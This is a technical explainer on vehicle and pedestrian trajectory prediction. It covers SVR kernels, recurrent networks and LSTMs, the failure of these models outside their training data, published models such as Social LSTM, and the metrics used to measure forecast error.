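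An engineer turns a track into training data by sliding a window along it. With a window of eight positions, the first row has positions 1 to 8 as inputs and position 9 as the target, the second has positions 2 to 9 as inputs and position 10 as the target, and so on. A track of 20 positions yields 12 rows. The inputs need a common scale, because otherwise the distance in the Gaussian kernel mostly reflects whichever quantity has the largest numbers.

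A standard SVR has a single output, so predicting a position on a flat road takes two models. *Accurate AI-Driven Emergency Vehicle Location Tracking in Healthcare ITS Digital Twin* (2025) uses one regressor for x and one for y to predict the positions of emergency vehicles, each with six input features. For a longer horizon, the engineer can feed each forecast back in as an input, as ARIMA does, or train separate regressors for every future step. The second method needs 24 regressors for the 12-step pedestrian protocol, and their combined outputs may not form a path that a person could walk.

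Izquierdo and colleagues compared step-by-step and direct prediction using neural networks on lateral position alone. At 4 seconds on the Spanish highway, the best step-by-step network had a mean error of 1.17 metres, compared with 0.73 metres for the direct network and 1.06 metres for assuming that the car would hold its lateral position. They attribute the step-by-step network's error to training that corrected only its next step, so it learned the car's short-term motion but not the shape of a lane change. An SVR that learns one step at a time has the same weakness.

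*Driving Path Stability in VANETs* (2019), which concerns networks of communicating vehicles, proposes four regressors: one for high, constant speed; one for slowing down and speeding up again, as in a turn; one for stopping; and one for pulling away. The method chooses a regressor based on the vehicle's recent speeds and positions and trains it on that vehicle's last k positions, much as one would refit an ARIMA model to each agent.

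### Far from the training data

The Gaussian kernel has a particular way of failing under covariate shift. Let d be the distance from a new history to the nearest support vector, and m the number of support vectors. Every kernel term is then at most exp(−d²/2s²), and every weight is at most C in size, so

|f(x) − b| ≤ mC exp(−d²/2s²).

As d grows, the right-hand side tends to zero and the forecast returns to the constant b, whatever the history contains.

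Suppose a model predicts the faster car's next step from its last step alone, with training steps from 4 to 6 metres, b equal to 5 metres and a kernel width of 1 metre. The car's 10-metre step is at least 4 metres from every training example, so each kernel term is at most exp(−8), or about 0.0003. With 100 support vectors and C = 1, the forecast step is within 4 centimetres of 5 metres. That forecast becomes the next input and lies in the middle of the training range, where the model has learned that a 5-metre step follows a 5-metre step. The forecast positions are therefore about 45, 50, 55 and 60 metres, the same as for a random walk with a mean step of 5 metres.

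A linear kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x, makes the forecast a linear function of the input, even beyond the range of the training data. If every training car held its speed exactly, an SVR with ε = 0 and a large C would learn that the next step equals the last, and its forecast for the faster car would be perfect. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 metres, SVR instead fits the flattest line that stays within the tolerance. That line is 0.5 + 0.9x, which is never more than 10 centimetres wrong between 4 and 6 metres, but its errors on the faster car build up to 4.5 metres.

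| SVR model | Forecast positions (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, constant 5 m | 45, 50, 55, 60 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Linear kernel, ε = 0.1 m | 49.5, 58.6, 67.2, 75.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Linear kernel, ε = 0 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 | 0 |

The linear kernel is more accurate here because the true rule is linear. If the line is wrong outside the training range, its error keeps growing with distance from that range, whereas a Gaussian model's forecast step stays near a typical value. Engineers usually choose between kernels by testing them on recorded data, but these tests may not reveal either behaviour. The best kernel can also change with conditions. When *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction* (2026) tuned SVR separately for three periods around the COVID-19 pandemic, a polynomial kernel performed best in the first and third and a linear one in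 the second.

A wider Gaussian kernel delays the return to the constant but can't prevent it. Long windows can make it happen sooner, because the squared differences add up over all the inputs. If each of 60 inputs shifts by half a kernel width, the similarity between a history and a training example it had matched exactly falls from 1 to 0.0006. Tuning would normally select a wider kernel for a longer window, which partly offsets this effect.

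The constant causes larger errors if the model forecasts coordinates instead of displacements. It is then a fixed position on the map, and the model predicts that a vehicle far outside the recorded area will move there.

A classifier with a Gaussian kernel has the same problem. Far from the training data, its score also tends to b, so the sign of b decides the label. With a narrow kernel and a large C, b is close to the average of the training labels, so the classifier picks the more common class. At an intersection where most recorded drivers stopped, it could label a driver approaching far faster than any of them as compliant.

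## Recurrent networks and LSTMs

A recurrent neural network stores its memory of a track as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates after each position. It uses the same weights at every step, so it can take a history of any length, while support vector regression needs a window of fixed length. An LSTM is a recurrent network that updates its memory differently from a simple one but turns that memory into a forecast in the same way.

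### The simple recurrent update

At each step, the network combines the new input xₜ, for example the agent's latest displacement, with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the update, which with the usual tanh function is

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b).

W and U are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The forecast is usually a linear function of the hidden state, called the readout:

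ŷₜ₊₁ = a + Vhₜ.

Without the tanh, the forecast would be a constant plus a weighted sum of past inputs, much like an autoregressive model. The tanh lets the network respond differently to the same displacement depending on what came before it. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) compares recurrent networks to nonlinear state-space models, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces the observations.

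### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the forecast error. To find that direction, the software treats the network as a stack with one layer per time step and works backwards from the error. The influence of the state at step k on the state at a later step t is a product with one factor for every step between them:

∂hₜ/∂hₖ = Dₜ U · Dₜ₋₁ U · … · Dₖ₊₁ U,

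where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the tanh at step i. These slopes never exceed 1. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the product shrinks exponentially with t − k if U shrinks every vector it multiplies. If U stretches some vectors, the product can grow exponentially instead, although it doesn't have to.

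If each factor is 0.9, 48% of the first position's influence remains after the 7 factors across the pedestrian protocol's 8 positions. Over the 50 positions in an Argoverse 2 history, only 0.6% remains, so the network can hardly learn from early positions. If each factor is 1.1, the influence of the first of those 50 positions grows about 107-fold, and a single update may change the weights so much that it undoes earlier training.

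Pascanu and colleagues address exploding gradients with gradient clipping, which scales any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold down to that threshold without changing its direction. Clipping doesn't help with vanishing gradients. Keeping the recurrent weight matrix U small also prevents explosions, but then information in the hidden state decays exponentially, so the network can't keep a long memory.

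### The LSTM cell

An LSTM adds a second list of numbers, the cell state cₜ, and uses gates to control what enters and leaves it. Each gate produces numbers between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function, sigm(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The cell performs six calculations at each step:

fₜ = sigm(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) (forget gate)

iₜ = sigm(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) (input gate)

c̃ₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) (candidate)

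cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ (cell state)

oₜ = sigm(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) (output gate)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) (hidden state)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep. A value near 1 leaves an entry almost unchanged, and a value near 0 erases it, which might be useful once a car has finished a turn. The candidate contains new information from the latest input, and the input gate sets how much of it to add. The output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, which feeds the readout and the next step's gates.

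The addition in the fourth line makes LSTMs easier to train. Along the direct path from cₜ₋₁ to cₜ, the influence of earlier positions is multiplied only by fₜ. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 61% of the first position's influence remains after 50 positions, compared with 0.6% in the example above.

The original LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate, so it could not reset its memory. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, trace that later addition and test eight variants of the standard cell on speech, handwriting and music. After 5,400 training runs, they found no variant significantly better than the standard one. The forget gate and the output activation, which is the tanh in the last line, were its most critical components. (Their standard cell also has peephole connections from the cell state to the gates, which the equations above leave out.)

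The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, is a simpler variant. It has no separate cell state and uses a single update gate uₜ to mix old and new:

hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ,

where h̃ₜ is a candidate between −1 and 1. A further gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. *Long-Term Prediction of Vehicle Trajectory Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) found GRU models both faster and more accurate than LSTMs at forecasting vehicles. Greff and colleagues describe an earlier comparison on other tasks as having mixed results, so the better choice probably depends on the data.

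### From a history to a forecast

Most recurrent trajectory predictors consist of two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the observed positions, and its final hidden state summarizes them. The decoder starts from that summary and produces the forecast, which can differ in length from the history. For example, *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) encodes 3 seconds of highway driving into 64 numbers and decodes 5 seconds of future motion.

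If the decoder returns a single path, training usually minimises the squared distance between forecast and true positions, summed over the horizon. A decoder can instead return a Gaussian distribution for each future position. On a flat road, this takes five numbers per step: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. Training then maximises the likelihood of the true positions. For one coordinate, this means minimising

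ln σ + (x − μ)²/2σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the network returns. If σ were fixed, this would be equivalent to minimising the squared error. Unlike the fixed σ of an ARIMA model, this σ is an output, so the network can learn to widen its forecast in situations that were hard to predict in training, such as the approach to a junction. But a network's σ reflects only the errors it made on training data, and it may stay narrow after a shift.

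The third option is a Gaussian mixture, with a separate path and probability for each manoeuvre. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) describes one such recurrent model, which predicts what drivers will do at urban single-lane roundabouts.

### Feeding forecasts back in

Many recurrent predictors forecast one step at a time and use each forecast as the next input. In training, the network usually receives the true previous position instead, so it isn't trained on inputs that contain its own errors. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) replaces true positions with predicted ones only during testing.

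Suppose a network predicts each step from the previous one and adds 10 centimetres too much every time. If a is the share of the previous step's error that carries over, the error in the kth forecast step is

eₖ = a · eₖ₋₁ + 0.1, starting from e₀ = 0,

and the position error is the sum of all the step errors so far. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the errors in metres are as follows.

| Share carried over (a) | Position error at 0.5 s | Position error at 2 s | Position error at 5 s |
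|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

A network that has learned that cars hold their speed also carries most of an error in predicted speed into the next step. Networks with the same one-step accuracy can therefore have very different errors at 5 seconds, depending on how much of each error they carry forward. The network may also receive histories that no real car would produce, because its own forecasts become part of its input. This causes covariate shift even on familiar roads.

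When a model forecasts several people together, one person's error can spread to others. Alahi and colleagues also use predicted positions for the neighbours, so a bad forecast for one pedestrian changes the inputs to the forecasts for everyone nearby.

A decoder can avoid feeding its own predictions back as input by producing all future positions at once. This lowered errors in tests by Izquierdo and colleagues and by Ma, but the positions may not form a drivable path, as with separate regressors for each step.

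### The average of two turns

At a T-junction, half the cars might turn left and half right after identical histories. Three seconds later, each car is 10 metres to the left or right of the line it approached on. If a network predicts a left turn, its squared error is 0 for half the cars and 400 m² for the other half, an average of 200 m². If it predicts the midpoint, it is wrong by 10 metres for every car, but the average squared error is only 100 m². Training to minimise squared error therefore pushes the network towards a path that no driver takes, straight ahead where there is no road.

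More training data doesn't stop a network from predicting the average of several possible trajectories, because that average minimizes the expected squared error. Deo and Trivedi give the example of a driver who wants to pass a slower vehicle and may accelerate into either the left or the right lane. The average of these two maneuvers is to accelerate while staying behind the slower vehicle.

Fitting a single Gaussian by maximum likelihood gives an estimate of the uncertainty, but the mean still lies between the possible paths. At the T-junction, the best fit has its mean at the centre and a standard deviation of 10 metres across the road, so its density is highest where no car goes. A mixture with two components can place one on each turn.

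Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, take another approach. Their network generates k candidate paths for each pedestrian, and part of the training loss counts only the error of the closest one:

loss = minₖ ‖y − ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾‖.

If one candidate turns left and another turns right, the loss is low whichever way the person goes. The remaining candidates don't affect the loss, however implausible they are, so Gupta and colleagues also train a second network to tell generated paths from real ones.

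### Three influential models

#### Social LSTM

Alahi and colleagues built Social LSTM to predict how pedestrians move through crowds. The model uses one LSTM per person, all with the same weights. Its main addition was social pooling, which passes information between the LSTMs of people who are close together. The model lays a grid over the area around each person, sums the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell, and gives the result to that person's LSTM at the next step. Each LSTM outputs a Gaussian distribution over the person's next position.

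Alahi and colleagues tested the model on five sets of recordings from two public datasets, ETH and UCY, each time training on four sets and testing on the fifth. The average error at the end of a 4.8-second forecast was 0.61 metres, compared with 0.98 for an LSTM without pooling and 0.97 for a linear Kalman filter. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions had an error of 0.64 metres, so most of the gain came from knowing where the neighbours were, and little from sharing hidden states. Pooling also reduced the paper's "average displacement error" from 0.44 to 0.27, but they define this as a mean square error, so it is not comparable with average displacement errors in metres.

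Gupta and colleagues later found no benefit from social pooling in their own comparison, where Social LSTM had an ADE of 0.72 metres and a plain LSTM had 0.70. They replaced the grid with a method that includes everyone in the scene and pools once instead of at every step, which made their model 16 times faster.

#### The highway LSTM

*An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Altché and de La Fortelle, 2018) applied the approach to ordinary highway traffic. Many earlier studies had used selected manoeuvres or a few drivers, but this one used all the trajectories in the NGSIM dataset's public recording of the US 101 highway, which covers more than 6,000 vehicles during 45 minutes of the morning rush. The inputs describe the target vehicle and nine vehicles around it, and include time to collision. The network forecasts the target's lateral position and forward speed at several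 horizons up to 10 seconds, without feeding its forecasts back in as inputs.

Its most useful addition was a bypass that sends the target vehicle's current position and speed straight to the output layer, so the LSTM only has to model changes from the current state.

| Network | Lateral error at 1 s (m) | Lateral error at 10 s (m) | Speed error at 1 s (m/s) | Speed error at 10 s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
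| With bypass | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.96 |
| Without bypass | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 2.89 |
| Average of four best networks | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 2.48 |

These are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error). The bypass made a large difference to the errors at 1 second but none to the speed error at 10 seconds, when the current speed is a poor predictor of future speed.

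Altché and de La Fortelle warn that such averages mostly reflect steady driving, which is far more common than lane changes. In one case they show, the 10-second lateral forecast lagged the real lane change by 8 or 9 seconds, so the network responded only when the manoeuvre was nearly over. A low average error therefore doesn't show that the network can warn a planner of a lane change in time. The test vehicles were also on the same highway during the same 45 minutes as the training vehicles, so the results don't measure how well the network would do elsewhere.

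#### Convolutional social pooling

Deo and Trivedi used the US 101 recordings and a similar set from Interstate 80. They kept the grid from Social LSTM but fitted it to the road, making it three lanes wide and 13 cells long, with each cell about the length of a car. They replaced Social LSTM's fully connected layer with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across neighbouring cells. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every cell, so what it learns about a car in one cell doesn't carry over to the next.

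Their second addition was a mixture of six Gaussians, one for each combination of three lateral manoeuvres (keep lane, change left or change right) and two longitudinal ones (normal driving or braking). For each example, training uses only the component for the manoeuvres the driver made, so each component learns the paths for its own combination instead of an average across all six.

| Model | RMSE at 1 s (m) | RMSE at 3 s (m) | RMSE at 5 s (m) | Negative log-likelihood at 5 s |
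|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (Kalman filter) | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| LSTM with fully connected pooling | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| LSTM with convolutional pooling | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| Same, with six manoeuvres | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

RMSE stands for root mean square error, and lower is better in every column. The plain LSTM was only 6% more accurate than constant velocity at 5 seconds, so the memory cell alone helped little on this data. Information about neighbouring cars helped much more. Adding manoeuvres raised the RMSE slightly, partly because the test counts only the most probable path, which sometimes follows the wrong manoeuvre. But it lowered the negative log-likelihood, so the distribution as a whole fitted the real paths better. This is consistent with the T-junction example, where the middle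 path has the lowest squared error.

Deo and Trivedi also ran a small test of covariate shift. They removed training examples with cars in odd-numbered cells of the target vehicle's lane, and test examples with cars in even-numbered ones. The two sets then shared no layout, although many layouts differed only by about a car length. The error with fully connected pooling rose almost to that of the plain LSTM, while convolutional pooling lost much less accuracy. Network design can therefore reduce the harm from a shift, at least if the designer knows which kind to expect.

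#### What replaced them

The transformers that succeeded recurrent networks also replace the pooling grid with attention. The survey by Xu and colleagues places mmTransformer (2021), which generates candidate paths and then refines them using attention, among the early contributions. Motion Transformer (MTR) gives each kind of motion its own learned query. This addresses averaging much as Deo and Trivedi's manoeuvres do, but without naming the manoeuvres in advance. DriveGPT scales the approach to billions of driving frames. DeMo (2024) still uses a form of recurrence, combining attention with Mamba, a newer kind of model that also carries a running state through the sequence.

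### Beyond the fastest car in the training data

Each entry of an LSTM's hidden state is the product of a gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1. The cell state can grow larger, but it passes through the tanh before reaching the readout. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) points out that this gives an LSTM the same output range as a simple tanh unit. If the forecast is a linear readout, ŷ = a + Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ, it follows that

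|ŷ − a| ≤ Σⱼ |vⱼ|.

Once training has fixed the weights, no history can push the forecast beyond this limit. The same holds for simple recurrent networks and GRUs.

Suppose an LSTM predicts the size of the next step, with a constant a of 5 metres and readout weights whose absolute values add up to 2 metres. Every forecast step is then between 3 and 7 metres, which covers the training cars' steps of 4 to 6 metres. But the faster car in the three-car example moves 10 metres per step. Starting from 40 metres, the LSTM's forecasts reach at most 47, 54, 61 and 68 metres, while the car reaches 50, 60, 70 and 80. The errors are at least 3, 6, 9 and 12 metres, so the ADE is at least 7.5 metres and the FDE at least 12 metres.

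Toller, Geiger and Hussain (2024) prove more generally in *Activation Bottleneck* that if any layer has a bounded output and the later layers are of the usual kinds, the whole network has a bounded output, so its error on an unbounded sequence can become arbitrarily large regardless of training. They also trained small LSTMs and GRUs on a straight line between −10 and 10 and tested them from −20 to 20. The standard versions had difficulty following the line, but versions with linear activations did not.

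The 2-metre bound in the example is an assumption, and a real network's bound may be much looser. With 128 hidden units, as in Social LSTM, and readout weights averaging 0.1 metres in size, the limit would be 12.8 metres either way. The network could then forecast a 10-metre step, but training would not ensure that it did. The bound is mainly useful for proving that accuracy on training speeds can't extend to all speeds, and it rarely gives the actual error. It limits the values a network can output, but not how far ahead the network can forecast a repeating pattern. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that recurrent networks fed with their own outputs could extrapolate reasonably well if the recent past was a reliable guide to the future.

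#### Changing what the network predicts

If the network predicts map coordinates, the bound on its outputs confines its forecasts to a fixed area. Subtracting the agent's last position from the inputs and targets removes this restriction, but the bound still limits the speeds the network can predict. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the same effect in general forecasting. Subtracting the latest trend value from each window prevents large values from saturating the network, but forecasts still cannot rise more steeply than the steepest trend in training.

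The engineer can also rescale by current speed, dividing every displacement by the last one observed and multiplying the forecast by that same displacement afterwards. The usual car's steps of 5 metres and the faster car's steps of 10 metres both become a sequence of ones, so the network receives the same input for both. If it forecasts the usual car correctly, it also forecasts 50, 60, 70 and 80 metres for the faster one.

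This works because holding a steady speed looks the same at any speed after rescaling, but braking at a given rate looks different at different speeds. The braking car loses 1 metre per step, or 20% of its initial step, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. For a car moving twice as fast, the same percentages imply 8 metres per second squared, close to the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road. Rescaling also fails for a stationary agent, since it would divide by zero, and it magnifies sensor noise when an agent is barely moving.

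Alternatively, the network can predict the change in velocity, and the forecast becomes

x̂ₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + Δ̂ₜ₊₁,

where Δ̂ₜ₊₁ is the network's output. This is the constant-velocity model with a learned correction. The output is still bounded, but the bound now limits acceleration, which varies less between a city street and a motorway than speed does.

If the inputs are raw displacements, the faster car's 10-metre steps are still outside the training data, and the network might return any correction within its range. That range must include Δ̂ = −1 metre for the network to forecast the braking car. With a range of ±1 metre at every step, the forecast could fall anywhere between constant braking and constant acceleration. If the inputs, like the output, are changes in displacement, both steady cars give the same row of zeros, so a network that forecasts one correctly also forecasts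 the other correctly.

| What the LSTM predicts | Forecast positions for the faster car (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 3 to 7 m | At most 47, 54, 61, 68 | At least 7.5 | At least 12 |
| Step relative to current speed | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in step of up to 1 m, from raw steps | Between 49, 57, 64, 70 and 51, 63, 76, 90 | At most 5 | At most 10 |
| Change in step, from changes in step | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0 | 0 |

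The zeros assume that the network forecasts the usual car exactly.

Toller and colleagues recommend a connection that skips the bounded layer, which has the same effect as adding the last displacement to the output. The highway LSTM has such a bypass. If its output layer is linear, its speed forecasts can follow the current speed beyond the training range, but Altché and de La Fortelle added the bypass to improve ordinary accuracy and did not test it on faster traffic. Toller and colleagues also suggest replacing the tanh with an unbounded function, but warn that this can make gradients explode. They advise against fixed scaling to the smallest and largest values in the data, because it can improve test results yet make the network fail when values go outside that range.

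A drawback of predicting changes is that differencing amplifies noise. If each position has an independent error of 0.1 metres, the change between two successive displacements has an error of about 0.24 metres, and a network with only changes as inputs has to detect the start of braking despite that noise. Altché and de La Fortelle smoothed their positions over 1 second before calculating speeds. A car on the road can smooth its measurements too, but it has no later readings to use, so it will detect braking with a delay.

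## How prediction error is measured

Engineers usually compare trajectory predictors by computing a single error metric for each one on recorded tracks. The ranking can depend on the metric, and the top-ranked predictor doesn't always make a car drive better.

### Errors in metres

Most measures start from the distance between the forecast and true positions k steps ahead,

e(k) = ‖x̂ₜ₊ₖ − xₜ₊ₖ‖.

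Over a horizon of H steps, the average displacement error, the final displacement error and the root mean square error are

ADE = [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(H)] / H

FDE = e(H)

RMSE = √([e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(H)²] / H).

In the three-car example, the braking car's true positions are 24, 27, 29 and 30 metres, and the constant-velocity model predicts 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres. The errors are 1, 3, 6 and 10 metres, so the ADE is 5 metres, the FDE is 10 metres and the RMSE is √36.5, or about 6 metres. Published figures also average over many agents.

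ADE gives every step equal weight, so a predictor can lower it by doing well in the first second, when forecasting is easy. It is also the same for the braking car's growing error as for a constant error of 5 metres. FDE measures only the error at the last step, so it is zero for a forecast that takes the wrong route to the right place. RMSE gives large errors extra weight. The 10-metre error accounts for half of the braking car's ADE but 68% of its total squared error. RMSE is never lower than ADE, and a wide gap between them means the errors are very uneven.

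All three depend on the horizon. Over the first second, the braking car's ADE is only 2 metres. All three also depend on which agents the average includes, because errors in metres tend to be smaller for slow pedestrians than for fast cars. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) averages its results over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, following the rules of a public forecasting challenge.

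The same name can refer to different formulas. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) defines "ADE" with a root mean square, which would make the braking car's error 6 metres instead of 5. Alahi and colleagues use "average displacement error" for a mean square error, which would be 36.5 square metres for the same car.

### Scoring only the best candidate

If a predictor returns K candidate paths, the usual scores count only the closest one:

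minADE = the lowest ADE among the K candidates

minFDE = the lowest FDE among the K candidates.

Suppose a predictor gives the constant-velocity path for the braking car and adds a second path that matches the car's braking exactly. Its minADE falls from 5 metres to zero and its minFDE from 10 metres to zero. But the planner still has to choose between the two paths. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to constant velocity and 0.1 to braking, a planner that uses the most probable path will use the constant-velocity path, with the same error as before.

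| Measure for the braking car | Constant velocity only | With the braking path added |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | 5 m | 0 m |
| minFDE | 10 m | 0 m |
| ADE of the most probable path | 5 m | 5 m |
| Mean ADE of all paths | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| ADE weighted by probability | 5 m | 4.5 m |

*Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports the mean error over 20 samples as well as the minimum, because a real system has little information for picking the best sample in advance. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the self-driving company Waymo, uses a probability-weighted mean. This requires confidence scores that are real probabilities, which many driving models don't provide.

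Best-of-K scores show whether the list contains a path close to the one actually taken, which matters most for a planner that prepares for every path on the list. However, an extra candidate can never worsen the score, so results for different values of K are not comparable. According to Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, early pedestrian benchmarks allow up to 20 candidates and Argoverse allows six. They also point out that an extra path can do harm in a real car. If one unlikely candidate has a pedestrian stepping off the pavement into the road, the car may brake for it.

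Zabolotnii and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that a model trained only on the error of its best candidate learns the square root of the true probability density, so it predicts unlikely futures too often. As a rough illustration, if 90% of cars hold their speed and 10% brake, the square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1, so a quarter of the candidates would brake.

When several agents interact, the error depends on whether the score uses the best candidate for each agent separately or one candidate for the whole scene. Suppose a model predicts two possible scenes at a junction, with car A going first and B waiting in one, and the reverse in the other. If both cars stop, separate scoring takes each car's path from the scene in which it waits, so the measured error is zero, although the model never predicted that both would stop. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports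 both scores on Argoverse 2. With six candidates and 4.5 seconds of history, sampled every 0.25 seconds, Wayformer's minFDE was 1.37 metres when scored by agent and 3.87 metres when scored by scene.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which minFDE exceeds a threshold r:

miss rate = (cases with minFDE > r) / (all cases).

With r = 2 metres, the constant-velocity prediction for the braking car is a miss, but a list of predictions that includes the braking path is a hit. A few extreme errors affect the miss rate less than they affect a mean, but errors of 2.1 and 20 metres count equally as misses. An error of 1.9 metres counts as a hit, even if it is sideways and more than half the width of a lane.

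### Scoring distributions and regions

If a predictor returns a probability density p over future positions, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much density it gave to the true one:

NLL = −ln p(true position).

For a normal distribution in one dimension, with standard deviation s and an error of e in its mean, this becomes

NLL = ln s + e²/2s² + ½ ln 2π,

which is the LSTM training loss from the previous section plus a constant. Lower is better. The first term penalises a forecast that is too wide and the second penalises one that is too narrow for its error.

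With σ = 0.2 metres, the ARIMA(0,2,0) forecast has a standard deviation of 1.1 metres at 2 seconds. The braking car is 10 metres short of the forecast, so the NLL is 42.7. A wider forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, would score 3.7. For a steady car whose forecast is exactly right, the narrow forecast scores 1.0 and the wide one 3.2. The narrow forecast has the lower average NLL as long as fewer than about 5% of cars brake like this, so a model can have a good average NLL even if its forecasts are narrow but far off in rare cases.

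NLL also needs a density. Schumann and colleagues left out likelihood-based measures because some of their models return only a fixed list of paths.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the prediction region:

coverage = (cases with the true position inside the region) / (all cases).

Coverage is the measure closest to a safety guarantee, but it doesn't account for the region's size. A region that includes the whole road has perfect coverage but leaves the planner no free space. Coverage can also vary between types of behaviour. The 95% interval in the example reaches about 2.1 metres either side of the forecast. If 5% of cars brake, and the interval contains every steady car but no braking car, coverage is still exactly the intended 95%.

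### Why a mean says little about safety

The distance a planner must keep from a forecast position depends on the largest errors it has to allow for. Suppose predictor A's 2-second forecasts are wrong by 0.2 metres for 95 of 100 cars and by 10 metres for the five that brake, while predictor B's are wrong by 1 metre for all 100. A has the lower mean error, at 0.69 metres, but a planner that has to allow for the braking cars must allow for errors of 10 metres with A and 1 metre with B.

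| | Mean FDE | RMSE at 2 s | Margin that covers 99 cars in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 0.69 m | 2.2 m | 10 m |
| Predictor B | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1 m |

A leaderboard sorted by mean FDE would put A first, although a planner using A needs ten times the margin. Sorting by RMSE would reverse the order. A high quantile of the error, such as the 99th percentile, gives the margin directly.

Errors at successive steps are also correlated. The braking car's errors all have the same sign and grow at every step, because one wrong assumption about its speed causes all of them. Suppose the error exceeds the planner's margin in 5% of cases at each of 40 steps. If the errors were independent, 87% of paths would exceed the margin at least once, but only 5% would if the same paths exceeded it at every step. The per-step rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from it how often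 a whole path stays within the margin and has to score whole paths instead, for example by the largest error on each one.

Correlation between examples also reduces the amount of evidence in a dataset. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* made 541 million training examples from 59.8 million driving segments by starting a new example every 1.5 seconds. This is sensible for training, but in a test set, nine overlapping windows from one drive are not nine independent tests, and a single unusual driver can appear in all of them.

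The direction of an error also matters, but FDE does not measure it. If the robot is following the braking car, a constant-velocity forecast puts the car 10 metres too far ahead, and the robot may run into it. A forecast that put the car 10 metres too far back would have the same FDE but would make the robot hang back unnecessarily. That error is usually less dangerous, although unnecessary hard braking has its own risks.

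*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) measures how strongly a robot's planning cost responds to a change in each agent's forecast position. The cost function is learned from example trajectories and has terms for reaching the goal, saving effort and avoiding collisions. In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had the same average displacement error (0.075) and final displacement error (0.15), but one veered into the robot's path and the other away from it. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the agent's true path.

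Their adjusted measure multiplies each agent's error by a weight based on this sensitivity:

weighted error = average over agents of [weight × error].

In the example, the weight is 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds the true path's, so the dangerous forecast gets 1.33 and the harmless one gets 1. Because the method uses a cost function, it doesn't depend on a particular planner. But the weights are only as accurate as the learned cost function, and the metric still averages the errors.

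### Accuracy on recordings and quality of driving

All of these scores are normally open-loop, meaning the predictor forecasts motion in a recording and its forecasts don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a planner acts on the forecasts, usually in a simulator, and the car's actions affect what it encounters next.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared the two for eight predictors, including constant velocity, an LSTM and Social LSTM. They trained the models on data from a traffic simulator, then used them to guide a car in the same simulator, with 50 scenarios per predictor. They used a simple planner that treated forecasts as certain and a more sophisticated one that allowed for uncertainty. Their driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness. They measured safety by how often the car came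 within 1 metre of another agent, because the more sophisticated planner rarely caused collisions.

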